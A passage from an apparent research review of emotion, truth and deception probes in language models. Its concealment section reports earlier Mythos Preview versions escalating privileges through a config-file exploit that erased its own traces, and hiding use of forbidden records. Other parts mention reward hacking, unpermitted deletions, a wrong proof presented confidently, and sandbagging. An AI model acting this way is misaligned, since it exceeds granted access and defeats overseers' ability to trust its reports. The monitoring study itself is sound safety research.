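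The result didn't depend much on wording. When Anthropic gave 90 of the questions a positive slant, the average sadness reading fell from 0.014 to 0.007. That change is small compared with the gap of 0.043 between questions about the model and messages from distressed users. But readings at this point in a conversation predict the tone of the coming reply, so they could have looked the same if post-training had only taught Mythos Preview to discuss its circumstances in a more even tone.

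A result from a later model, Claude Mythos 5, raises the same problem. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos* reports that readings for joy and tranquillity rose, and readings for sadness and fear fell, when a question opened with a greeting from Anthropic's model welfare team. The greeting doesn't change the circumstances the question is about. People may also feel better when a sympathetic interviewer asks how they are, so the shift could still reflect an emotion. But a welfare interview is a recognisable kind of situation with a usual tone, and a vector that tracked that kind of situation would shift in the same way.

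The Mythos Preview card repeats the Sonnet 4.5 study's caveats about shared and short-lived representations, and Anthropic does not treat these readings as evidence for or against subjective experience. Where the probes agree with the model's behaviour or self-reports, Anthropic counts this as "modest evidence" that all of them track something real about how the model processes its situation. This could be true even if the vectors represent situations rather than emotions.

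### High-stakes tasks and "desperate" readings

Anthropic also compared the readings with the model's preferences among 3,600 tasks, most of them modelled on real requests. It offered the tasks in pairs, had the model carry out the one it preferred, and used the choices to give each task an Elo rating. It then measured the correlation between a task's rating and each emotion's reading just before the reply.

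| Model | Highest correlations with preference | Lowest correlations with preference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | surprised 0.42, ecstatic 0.39, exasperated 0.39 | indifferent −0.61, resigned −0.54, sluggish −0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ecstatic 0.62, surprised 0.58, alarmed 0.49 | compassionate −0.57, skeptical −0.53, self-conscious −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | surprised 0.44, enraged 0.44, inspired 0.39 | self-conscious −0.61, docile −0.52, skeptical −0.37 |
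| Claude Mythos Preview | awestruck 0.50, amazed 0.49, infatuated 0.47 | indifferent −0.61, resigned −0.54, docile −0.54 |

Preference correlated with arousal in all four models (0.35 to 0.43), while its correlation with pleasantness ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the pleasantness of an emotion largely determined how well it predicted preference. The two results needn't conflict, because the Sonnet 4.5 readings came from the words that named an activity and the newer ones came from the point just before a reply. Many of the preferred tasks are difficult or involve someone in trouble, so Anthropic suggests that the models represent heightened engagement on these tasks, but not necessarily positive feeling.

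The correlations make more sense if the readings partly reflect the tasks, because it would be odd for an assistant to prefer tasks that enrage or alarm it. Mythos Preview's favourites included a request from an employee with evidence that a vice-president was underreporting events in a drug trial, a situation that is alarming regardless of who reads about it.

An even clearer case is Anthropic's test asking Mythos Preview to choose the most helpful task instead of the one it preferred. "Desperate" then had the highest correlation of any emotion, at 0.48. People who badly need help are often desperate, so these readings probably reflect the users' predicaments. One of the model's highest-rated tasks came from a small business owner who had missed a loan deadline by three days because of a hospital stay. A "desperate" reading there could come from the user's emotion or from the missed deadline,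 and neither would make the Assistant desperate.

### Peiris's argument

Peiris, of Cambridge's Institute of Astronomy, drew on the Mythos Preview card to set out two hypotheses. One is that the vectors track functional emotions, which drive the model's behaviour. The other is that the model represents features of its situation, such as how tight the constraints are, how many actions are open to it, whether it can undo the consequences and how likely it is that someone is watching, and then does what usually follows in such a situation. On the second hypothesis, the emotion vectors capture only the part of the situation that overlaps with human emotion words.

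The argument has five steps:

1. A story vector recovers whatever correlates with the emotion label.
2. People describe situations in emotional language, so representations of situations correlate with emotion labels.
3. Most of the published results, including the effects of steering, would therefore look much the same on either hypothesis.
4. Three kinds of episode in the Mythos Preview card fit the situational hypothesis better.
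5. Some features of a situation may lie at right angles to all 171 emotion vectors, so a monitor that relies on those vectors could miss dangerous behaviour.

The first three steps are sound. Sofroniew and colleagues concede that details of the story settings may partly confound their vectors. Peiris replies that this understates the problem, because any method that starts from human emotion labels will have it. That claim is slightly too strong. The problem arises because the emotion determines the plot, and researchers could write stories in which the two vary independently. The published method does not do this, so the objection holds for the vectors now in use.

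The argument is weaker at the fourth step, which has to show that situations are the better explanation. The first kind of episode involves destructive actions. Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Claude had, without permission, done something hard to reverse, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. It cut each transcript off just before the act and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely. Likewise, in unsteered runs, readings for pleasant emotions were higher before a destructive action than before a pause to think, and readings for unpleasant emotions were lower.

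The second kind of episode is repeated failure, where "desperate" readings sometimes rise before reward hacking. Unpleasant emotions therefore appear to protect against one sort of misbehaviour and to precede another, and Peiris argues that the functional-emotions hypothesis has no single explanation for both. The situational hypothesis explains both on the basis that the model acts boldly when it has a clear path and takes shortcuts when it has none.

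But people also behave like this. A cheerful person may delete a folder without checking what is in it, and a desperate one may cheat in an exam. Anthropic offers an explanation of this kind, in which unpleasant emotions make the model stop and think, much as people ruminate when they feel bad. Peiris anticipates this reply and objects that the hypothesis becomes hard to falsify if each misdeed can be explained by a different emotion. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the alternative. Peiris chose the description "a decisive agent with a clear path" after seeing what the model did, and the rule that a model does whatever suits its situation could fit almost any result. Neither hypothesis gains much support here until someone uses it to predict an episode.

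### The failed proof

Peiris gives particular weight to a transcript in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that has no proof. The "desperate" reading rose as the model's attempts failed and it wrote things like "ugh" and "I'm stuck". The reading fell when the model settled on a trivial version of the problem, with the free variables set to zero. The model went over this approach 56 times, and "desperate" jumped again when the model briefly doubted the approach. Towards the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

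Peiris argues that if the vectors track emotions, it is odd for the satisfaction vector to activate when the model gives a wrong answer, since the model has achieved nothing. If the vectors track situations, the activation is not odd, because the model has gone from having no path to an answer to presenting finished work.

This doesn't seem right. People can be satisfied with a wrong proof, because satisfaction depends on whether you think you have succeeded. If the model thought its proof was good, we should expect a functional emotion of satisfaction. If it knew that it had proved only the trivial version, the reading might be closer to relief at having something to submit. The situational hypothesis also has to appeal to the model's own view, because the inequality was unprovable throughout, so the actual situation never improved. Both hypotheses therefore have to be about the situation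 as the model represents it, and we can't use this transcript to decide between them.

### The test on concealment

The third kind of episode is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use the vectors as an alarm. In two internal coding sessions, earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then covered up the violation.

In one of these, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to inject code into a configuration file so the code would run with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the exploit to disable itself afterwards. According to a comment in the code, this would keep later file comparisons clean.

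In the other, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search accidentally returned the answer. The model submitted it without saying how it had found it, and widened the confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

Anthropic studied these sessions with two other tools. One is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activity into many features without using emotion labels. Researchers then name each feature after the kind of text on which it is most active. The other is an activation verbaliser, which translates the activity at a token into words. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during the cover-ups. The verbaliser's output described growing excitement while the model was building the exploit, but "cleanup to avoid detection" while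 it was removing the traces. The card doesn't report emotion probe readings for either session.

Peiris therefore proposes running the emotion probes on the same transcripts, and notes that Anthropic may already have done this internally. If the emotion readings stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion vectors don't capture what matters for safety. If the readings show a clear pattern that goes with those features, the emotional description remains tenable. The exploit is an especially good test because it has two phases. Peiris expects emotion readings to continue through both if the functional-emotions hypothesis is right, but to go flat during the cleanup if the situational one is.

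This would be a good test of whether emotion probes are enough for monitoring, but a poorer test of whether "desperate" is the right name for the "desperate" vector. Misdeeds needn't all involve functional emotions, and people can hide things calmly, so flat readings during a cover-up would be weak evidence about what the vector represents when it does respond. Strong readings would also leave the question open, because concealment is a situation that people describe in emotional terms, such as guilt and fear of discovery.

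Peiris also suggests comparing the directions themselves. Anthropic did this for a feature that represents unsafe and risky code. The ten most similar emotion vectors were all unpleasant and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but the cosine similarities were only about 0.13. A single vector with that similarity accounts for $0.13^2$, or 1.7 percent, of the feature's squared length. The same comparison for the concealment features would be cheap, but it should use all the emotion vectors together. If $P$ projects onto the space that the vectors span and $f$ is a feature of length one, the share of $f$ inside that space is

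$$\lVert Pf \rVert^2 .$$

This share can be large even when no single vector is very similar to $f$. It should also be compared with the share expected by chance. In a model of Gemma 2 27B's size, with 4,608 numbers per token, a random direction would have about 3.7 percent of its squared length inside the space spanned by 171 emotion vectors.

The autoencoder features don't all support the situational hypothesis. In another episode, Mythos Preview had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering this, a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active. The autoencoder had found that feature without any stories labelled "guilty", which suggests that the story method doesn't simply impose emotion-like concepts on the model. But researchers chose the feature's name, and they could easily have given the same name to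 a feature that responds whenever someone breaks a rule.

Peiris also proposes checking whether features linked to reward hacking become active before the "desperate" reading rises, or at the same moment. If they did, Peiris would count desperation as a by-product of the situation and not a cause of the cheating. The order of events can't establish this, because a person usually notices that there is no way out before becoming desperate, and the desperation may still lead them to cheat. The steering results also show that activity along the "desperate" direction can contribute to cheating.

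### Whether the vectors reorganise processing

Goldenberg and Gross require more than a correct emotion label. On their account, emotions involve interpreting a situation and reorganising attention, decisions and motivation in response. They find partial support for the interpretation in Claude and little for the reorganisation.

Goldenberg and Gross argue that the vectors are concepts, because people assemble an emotion afresh each time, whereas Claude's vector for fear is always the same. They draw on a large review of brain imaging that found no consistent and specific pattern of brain activity for each emotion, and on later work that found the patterns vary between people and occasions. But the vector's consistency comes partly from the method, since averaging over 1,200 stories gives a single vector however much the stories differ. The imaging studies also compare different brains, while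 every recording of Claude comes from the same network. To test the objection, researchers would need to measure how much the activity varies from one frightening story to another, which the average hides.

Their doubt about the second function is more serious, because a language model carries out the same fixed sequence of computations for every token, with no faster or slower route for an emergency. They would want to see lasting and interpretable changes in attention, processing speed and the kind of response the model gives. They don't require a body, and accept that a group of people can have a collective emotion if a threat narrows the group's attention and speeds up its decisions.

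The fixed sequence still leaves room for the model to vary how it reaches a decision. Attention depends on the model's current activity, so adding a vector can change which earlier tokens the model draws on. The model can also take longer over a decision by writing out more reasoning first. In the experiments on destructive actions, steering with "paranoid" or "frustrated" vectors made the model more likely to stop and reason before it acted, and steering with "peaceful" made it less likely. This comes close to what Goldenberg and Gross ask for, because the vectors changed how the model reached a decision as well as what it decided.

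There are two reasons not to read too much into this result. Vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" also made the model deliberate more, so the change isn't specific to emotions. Also, according to Goldenberg and Gross, fear speeds up people's decisions about threats, whereas the paranoia vector slowed the model down.

There is also some evidence of lasting changes. Anthropic averaged the emotion readings over 40 cases of what it calls answer thrashing, a rare fault in which the model tries to write one word and keeps producing another. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply at the first wrong word, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal when the model recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse. An emotion should last about as long as the situation that provokes it, and a representation of the situation should last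 exactly that long, so this pattern fits both. To tell them apart, we would need evidence that what the probes measure keeps affecting the model's behavior for some time after the problem has gone away.

Nicole Rust sets a lower standard in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*. She compares the word "emotion", applied to Claude, to the word "memory", applied to a laptop, which stores and retrieves information without remembering as we do. By that standard, the word "emotion" fits the "desperate" pattern because the pattern helps shape how Claude solves problems. Her example is the coding session in which Claude was running low on tokens and went on to write that it needed to be efficient. But efficiency is sensible whenever tokens are short, so the example doesn't show whether the pattern represents desperation or the shortage.

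### Appraisal as part of emotion

The best reply to Peiris is that the two hypotheses may be compatible. Many psychologists think that emotions arise when people appraise, or evaluate, their situation. Goldenberg and Gross write that people appraise such things as whether the situation is new, whether it bears on their concerns, whether they can control it, and who caused it. Several of Peiris's features are close to these. Tight constraints and few available actions amount to low control, and a persistent goal is a concern that the situation bears on. Needing something and having almost no way left to get it is a situation, but it is also much of what it means to be desperate.

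On this view, the extra component $d_S$ partly belongs in the vector. Running out of options is part of desperation, so removing $d_S$ completely would be a mistake. The risky-code feature suggests that Claude, too, represents situations together with their emotional associations. When Anthropic steered strongly towards that feature in a session where the model was searching for credentials, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to go on. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative connotation, which can trigger something like guilt.

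This reply is limited because appraisal is only part of an emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists appraisal alongside pleasantness, arousal, self-relevance and several other dimensions, and adds that the emotion must alter later processing and action. Self-relevance is the difficult dimension for story vectors. Someone reading about a bankrupt airline can see that its managers have no options left, but the reader isn't desperate because the airline isn't theirs. Claude's "desperate" reading on the business owner's loan request may likewise be an accurate appraisal of the owner's position. The appraisal is the Assistant's own only if it is about the Assistant's goals and options.

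The reply also does not address Peiris's fifth step. Some features of a situation, such as how likely it is that someone is watching, have no obvious emotion word. These features might strongly affect whether a model conceals something, and 171 emotion vectors could miss them.

One transcript gives some idea of how emotions might differ from the situations that go with them. A software tool that Mythos Preview needed for a simple question returned nothing 847 times in a row. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose towards the end as the model drafted its apology. The tool's fault stayed the same while the readings changed, so they can't have tracked only the fault. They could have tracked the number of failed attempts, or even the model's wording, since it wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate".

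Comparing the "desperate" and "resigned" vectors would be more informative. Both words fit someone who has run out of options, but a desperate person keeps looking for a way out and a resigned one stops. If, on equally hopeless tasks, activation of the "desperate" vector rose before the model reward hacked and activation of the "resigned" vector rose before it admitted failure, the lack of options couldn't explain the difference.

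## Truth probes and the question of whose belief they read

Nobody has an independent record of how desperate Claude was at 501,000 tokens, so researchers can't check the probe's reading. Belief is easier to test. Researchers know whether a sentence is true and often know who would have believed it, so they can check whether a probe tracks the facts or the beliefs of the character the model is playing.

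### Building a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, set the pattern for this work. They wrote thousands of simple statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", half of them true and half false. They ran Llama 2 models over the statements and recorded the residual stream at the full stop, where the model seems to gather up information about the whole sentence. The probe is the average activity on true statements minus the average on false ones:

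$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}} .$$

The arithmetic is nearly the same as for a story vector, but the labels come from an atlas or a dictionary instead of a prompt to a story writer.

Truth probes seem to detect more than how likely a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. In one set of negated statements, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Probes trained on likely and unlikely endings did worse than chance on such statements, whereas truth probes generalised well. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95 percent accurate on Spanish vocabulary.

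Marks and Tegmark also added the direction to the model's activity as it processed false statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from one version of the probe moved the model's verdict 85 percent of the way to its usual verdict on true statements. A direction built from likely and unlikely text moved it 70 percent of the way, a result they could not explain.

### Four things the probe might read

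A high reading on a sentence could indicate any of these:

- **The sentence is true.**
- **The model holds it true.** This differs from the truth wherever the model is mistaken.
- **The present speaker believes it.** The speaker could be the Assistant, the user or a character.
- **A typical author of this text would write it.** *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives the example of a document that calls rutabagas sentient. To continue it well, a model has to predict what else someone with that belief would say.

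All four give the same answer for "Baghdad is in China". Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, and they concede that their probes can't separate truth from what people commonly believe. To tell the four apart, researchers need sentences for which the answers differ.

### Alice's opinion

An early warning came from a method that uses no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which answers each question both "yes" and "no" and looks for a direction that treats the two answers as opposites. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two answers, training minimises

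$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities near one half. The hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies these conditions. Let $h$ be 1 if a character called Alice likes a film and 0 if she doesn't, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Both terms of the loss are then zero, whatever the truth about the film.

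Farquhar and colleagues observed this in practice with the model Chinchilla 70B. They gave it film reviews, each with a sentence saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, assigned at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice never stated an opinion on the final example, but the prompt showed that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The contrast-consistent probes differed from one another only in their random starting values, and almost half of them predicted her wrong answer.

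It is less clear whether these probes had found a representation of Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the first experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, so the speaker would be expected to state her opinion next.

Labels fix the particular fault shown in the proof, and a probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments. Story vectors use labels too. But a label records what the researcher knows, and Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined way to label what the model knows. The label "desperate" on a story has the same limitation, because it records what the character was meant to feel.

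### Noor's milk and Anna's cup

If a model represents other people's beliefs, researchers should be able to distinguish those representations from its representations of the facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for them in Mistral-7B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each version ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains, which can be true in the story, true according to Noor, both or neither.

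Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the model's individual attention heads. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true in the story. On most heads, they predicted whether Noor believed it no better than chance, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they exceeded 80 percent accuracy. Steering the model along a direction for "Noor believes it and it is false" raised its accuracy on false-belief questions from 33 to 66 percent but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95 to 85 percent.

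The word "self" in the title is too strong. Zhu and colleagues use the model's "own belief" to mean the view of an all-knowing reader of the story. What happens to Noor's milk doesn't affect the model, and the experiment doesn't separate what the model believes from what the story states.

Later work has confirmed the basic finding and complicated it. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that different perspectives can be decoded separately in models that process video. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), experiments showed that representations of other people's beliefs improve with model size but change with irrelevant details of the prompt, while the representation of the all-knowing view is fairly stable.

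The most informative follow-up is by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then asked either what Anna believes or what colour the cup is. They copied small parts of the model's activity from one example into another to see which parts changed the answer. One part holds a colour, and altering it affected answers about reality roughly as much as answers about Anna's belief. Another part, active at the point of the question, determines whether the model reports the belief or the reality.

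So the model stores "blue" in a form that doesn't indicate whether it is a fact or only Anna's opinion, and a probe for the colour would detect "blue" without showing whose belief it was. Emotions may work in a similar way. The "calm" reading that returned when a text referred to a calm friend as "her" would fit a model that stores everyone's emotions in the same form and represents whose they are separately. But nobody has run the copying experiment on emotions, and a colour is much simpler to store.

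### Darwin and the luminiferous ether

Noor is a character the model reads about. To find out what happens when the model plays the character, Sturgeon, Africa and Black used historical figures in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. Darwin in 1882 would have accepted that the luminiferous ether transmits light waves, which physicists have since rejected. The four candidates therefore make different predictions about the probe:

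| What the probe reads | Reading on the ether, no persona | Reading on the ether, playing Darwin |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | Low | Low |
| What the model holds true | Low | Low |
| What the present speaker believes | Low | High |
| What a typical author would write | Low | High |

A role could also shift the readings on all statements at once, so the researchers needed a comparison. For each of 15 personas (ten real people and five types, such as an Athenian chronicler), they had a model write 120 "era-believed" statements like the one about the ether, and 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics, which are false today and which the persona would also have rejected. An era-false statement for Darwin might be that light from the Sun reaches the Earth instantly, since astronomers had known for two centuries that light takes time to travel.

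To see what the comparison measures, suppose the reading on statement $s$ is

$$r(s) = a\,M(s) + b\,P(s) + c,$$

where $M(s)$ is 1 if the model holds the statement true and 0 otherwise, $P(s)$ is the same for the speaker, and $c$ is a background level that depends on the prompt. When the model becomes Darwin, the reading on the ether changes by $b$ plus the change in $c$. The reading on instant sunlight changes only by the change in $c$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $b$, the weight of the speaker's belief.

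The researchers trained their probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements and used it in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. Under a system prompt describing the persona, Llama identified itself as the character every time. At one layer, the average score of era-believed statements fell by 0.91, while that of era-false statements fell by 1.88. The score for the claim that the ether exists would therefore have fallen even while the model was playing a man who believed it, but by less than the score for the claim that sunlight arrives instantly. In Qwen, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the difference between the two groups was only 0.033.

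Even this small effect may not reflect Darwin's belief. If it did, the probe's scores for statements that are true today but that the persona would have rejected should fall by a similar amount, relative to truths the persona accepted. This did not happen under prompting.

Another experiment replaced the system prompt with questions and answers about the persona's life. Llama identified as the character 25 percent of the time with ten question-answer pairs and 50 percent with 32, but the difference between era-believed and era-false statements was 0.88 in both cases. A shuffled mix of facts about the other personas still produced a difference of 0.67 in Llama, but had no such effect in Qwen. Much of the effect in Llama therefore seems to come from a general historical setting, which makes old-fashioned claims look less wrong.

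The researchers put each statement in the user's turn, so a probe for the present speaker's belief might have reflected the user's opinion instead of Darwin's. But the results changed little when they put the statements in the model's own turn.

### Where the representations begin to shift

Training can change a model more deeply than a prompt can. The researchers fine-tuned models on 300 answers written in character. They also used Open Character Training, which first trains a model to follow a written description of a character's voice and outlook, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they included models that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice. This effect, called emergent misalignment, also occurs after training on insecure code.

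They tested behaviour by putting a false claim in the model's mouth and asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depend on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Rise of false claims towards "true" (0 to 1) | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
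| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows use era-believed statements, and the rise for Open Character Training is relative to era-false statements. The rise in the last row is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them.

A model fine-tuned on Darwin's answers will talk about the ether as Darwin would, but it usually backs down when challenged. With Open Character Training, it usually maintains its answer, and the probe's reading begins to change. This is also the first method to lower the readings on modern truths that the persona's era rejected. The Llama models trained this way denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The effects in Qwen were about half as large or less, and the readings on modern truths clearly fell for only ten of the 15 personas.

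The size of the shift is uncertain even in Llama, because deep training also changes the direction that best separates true from false. At a late layer, a probe retrained on each new model measured a difference of 0.20 between era-believed and era-false statements. The original probe measured 0.04, or 0.39 after the researchers reset the ends of its scale. All three estimates are positive, so the shift is probably real, but a probe carried over from before training can give a badly wrong estimate of its size.

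Standing firm is also an imperfect measure of belief. The models with emergent misalignment defended false claims about ordinary facts too, even though the probe's scores for those claims hardly rose. Apparently they had become less likely to back down in general. For the models fine-tuned on 300 answers, the probe's score for a statement weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (a correlation of 0.21).

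### Conversations that reverse the reading

Other experiments found that giving a model a role can completely change a probe's reading, without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and took readings on both possible answers. For each question, they subtracted the reading on the wrong answer from the reading on the correct one, then added up the differences. A negative total means that, overall, the probe rated the wrong answers as truer than the correct ones.

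In the first test, the user announces a game of opposite day. After a few exchanges, the probe rated wrong answers as more factual than right ones. Nobody in this game believes the wrong answers, so the probe was measuring something closer to which answer the conversation called for, not the speaker's belief.

Lampinen and colleagues then trained a new probe to give the right answer both in ordinary examples and in opposite-day ones. They replayed a conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious, and another in which it talks about chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same on general science questions but reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation. The chakra conversation is the better evidence, because there is no agreed answer to whether a model is conscious.

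One explanation is that the model simply takes in what the conversation has asserted. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) gives some support to this, showing that a premise's position along a truth direction partly determines that of a related conclusion. But two of Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that the readings depend instead on the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. And the readings barely changed when the model had written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, although the story asserted many false things.

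Why these readings reversed when Darwin's hardly moved is unclear. In the chakra conversation, the model had already taken a position on the subject of the questions, while Darwin's prompt described him and his period without mentioning the ether. Lampinen and colleagues also took their readings on the word "yes" or "no", where a truth probe may be more likely to detect whether an answer suits the conversation. Testing the ether statements after a long conversation in which Darwin defends the ether would help settle this.

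### Implications for emotion probes

Changing the persona helps show whose belief a probe reads. In the Darwin experiments, the probe's reading mostly stayed the same when the persona changed, so it was mostly not reading Darwin's belief. In the chakra conversation, the reading changed with the persona, so the probe was not reading a fixed belief of Gemma's. Both are truth probes of much the same kind, so researchers can't tell from a probe's name whose belief it reads. They have to test it in the setting where they want to use it.

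A probe for catching lies should give the same reading when the model plays a character, because its purpose is to compare the model's statements with what the model represents as true. An emotion probe needs to respond to the character being played if it is to measure the Assistant's own state, because the Assistant is itself one of the model's characters. The sensitivity of story vectors to the speaker is therefore not a flaw.

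When Llama plays Darwin, researchers can compare the character's belief in the ether with the modern physics they know the model has learned. They can't make the same comparison for emotion, because when Claude plays a frightened character, they have no record of what Claude would otherwise feel about the same events. Sofroniew and colleagues' dialogues with two separate emotions come closest, but they distinguish one character from another, not a character from the model.

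Negative results from prompted role-play may also not apply to the Assistant, which developers create by training. If Open Character Training changes representations that a prompt barely affects, the Assistant's states could be more deeply rooted than those of a character Claude plays for one conversation. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) supports this possibility. The researchers trained ten open models only on brief reactions that would follow from a belief about oneself, such as being worthless. The models' answers then shifted towards that belief by 14 to 24 percentage points on parts of a clinical questionnaire that the training had not covered. These changes in answers don't show whether a vector for sadness or shame would have registered the change inside the models.

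*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found general truth directions alongside narrower ones for particular kinds of truth, and the narrower ones were better for steering. Emotions could have the same structure, with a general direction for desperation and narrower ones for particular speakers or situations. A story vector is averaged over many characters, so it would tend to capture the general direction and miss anything specific to the Assistant's desperation.

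## Whether lie detectors trained on scripted lies catch a model's own lies

Researchers have already tested lie detectors in a way that they have not tested emotion probes. They train a probe on lies they prompted the model to tell, then check whether it catches lies the model tells for other reasons. Probes that detect one kind of lie almost perfectly sometimes do worse than chance on another.

A model can say something false in at least four ways:

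- It makes a mistake, for example about an event that happened after its training data ends.
- It lies on instruction, because a system prompt tells it to answer a trivia question wrongly.
- It lies in character, as when it plays a secret service agent who assures the President that nothing has gone wrong.
- It lies unprompted, for example by denying that it knows how to do something dangerous, although it answers questions on the subject correctly elsewhere.

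A model that says something false by mistake isn't lying, because it doesn't believe otherwise. Unprompted lies are the most important for a monitor to catch, but models rarely tell them, so researchers mostly train probes on lies that models are instructed to tell or tell while playing a character.

### The honesty direction

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues had a model process true statements twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be dishonest. The words of the statement were the same both times, so any difference in activity came from the instruction. For statement $i$, cut off after its $k$-th token, the difference is

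$$d_{i,k} = h^{\text{honest}}_{i,k} - h^{\text{dishonest}}_{i,k} .$$

They reversed the sign of half of these differences and took the direction along which the results varied most. The reversals were needed because finding that direction involves subtracting the average, which would otherwise remove what the differences have in common. On statements they had held back, they could use the direction to identify, more than 90 percent of the time, which instruction the model had received.

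They then tested the detector on a model that was given a motive to lie but wasn't told to. The model plays a student who got a D− and has secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. At first the model answers that it would admit to the D−. When the user adds that the student must avoid a bad grade, the model answers that it would claim a B+, and the dishonesty score rises.

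However, the score also rose in the honest answer, on the words "say that I did better" in a sentence about resisting the temptation to lie. The detector therefore responded to the subject of lying as well as to lying. The "afraid" reading is ambiguous in the same way when Claude writes about the "risk of sudden death" from mixing drugs.

Adding the honesty direction made a model that had been told to lie name the world's highest mountain correctly, and subtracting it made an honest model lie. The direction can therefore affect what the model says, but a direction that encoded only whether the model had been told to lie would have the same effect.

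### Apollo's deception probes

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed this method further in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). It used two training sets, one of paired instructions and one of role-playing scenarios. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the paired instructions, a system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers insert the start of a fact, such as "The blue whale is the", as the model's reply. They leave out the last five tokens of each fact so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true. The probe is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the residual stream.

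Apollo tested the probe in much richer settings. In one, a model acting as a trading bot makes an illegal insider trade and then hides it from its boss. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety test. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in settings like these, even though it was trained only on unfinished sentences about topics such as whales.

A monitor also needs a threshold, and Apollo set its threshold so that about 1 percent of ordinary replies would raise a false alarm. The reported catch rate at that threshold was at least 96 percent. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the method scores each reply by the average of its token scores. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on the role-playing tests from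 96 to 73.2 percent. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

The false alarms also suggest that the probe measures something broader than deception. Natarajan and colleagues found that it flagged a lot of harmless fiction. In another case, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson was told to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving out information. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

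### Wider tests

Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B using Apollo's paired-instruction recipe and tested it on ten datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 when the model had to convince the user of something false about itself, but only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. It was 0.374, worse than guessing, on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally.

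The direction learned from scripted lies often failed to pick up a usable signal in the model. When the researchers trained a probe on examples from each dataset itself, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

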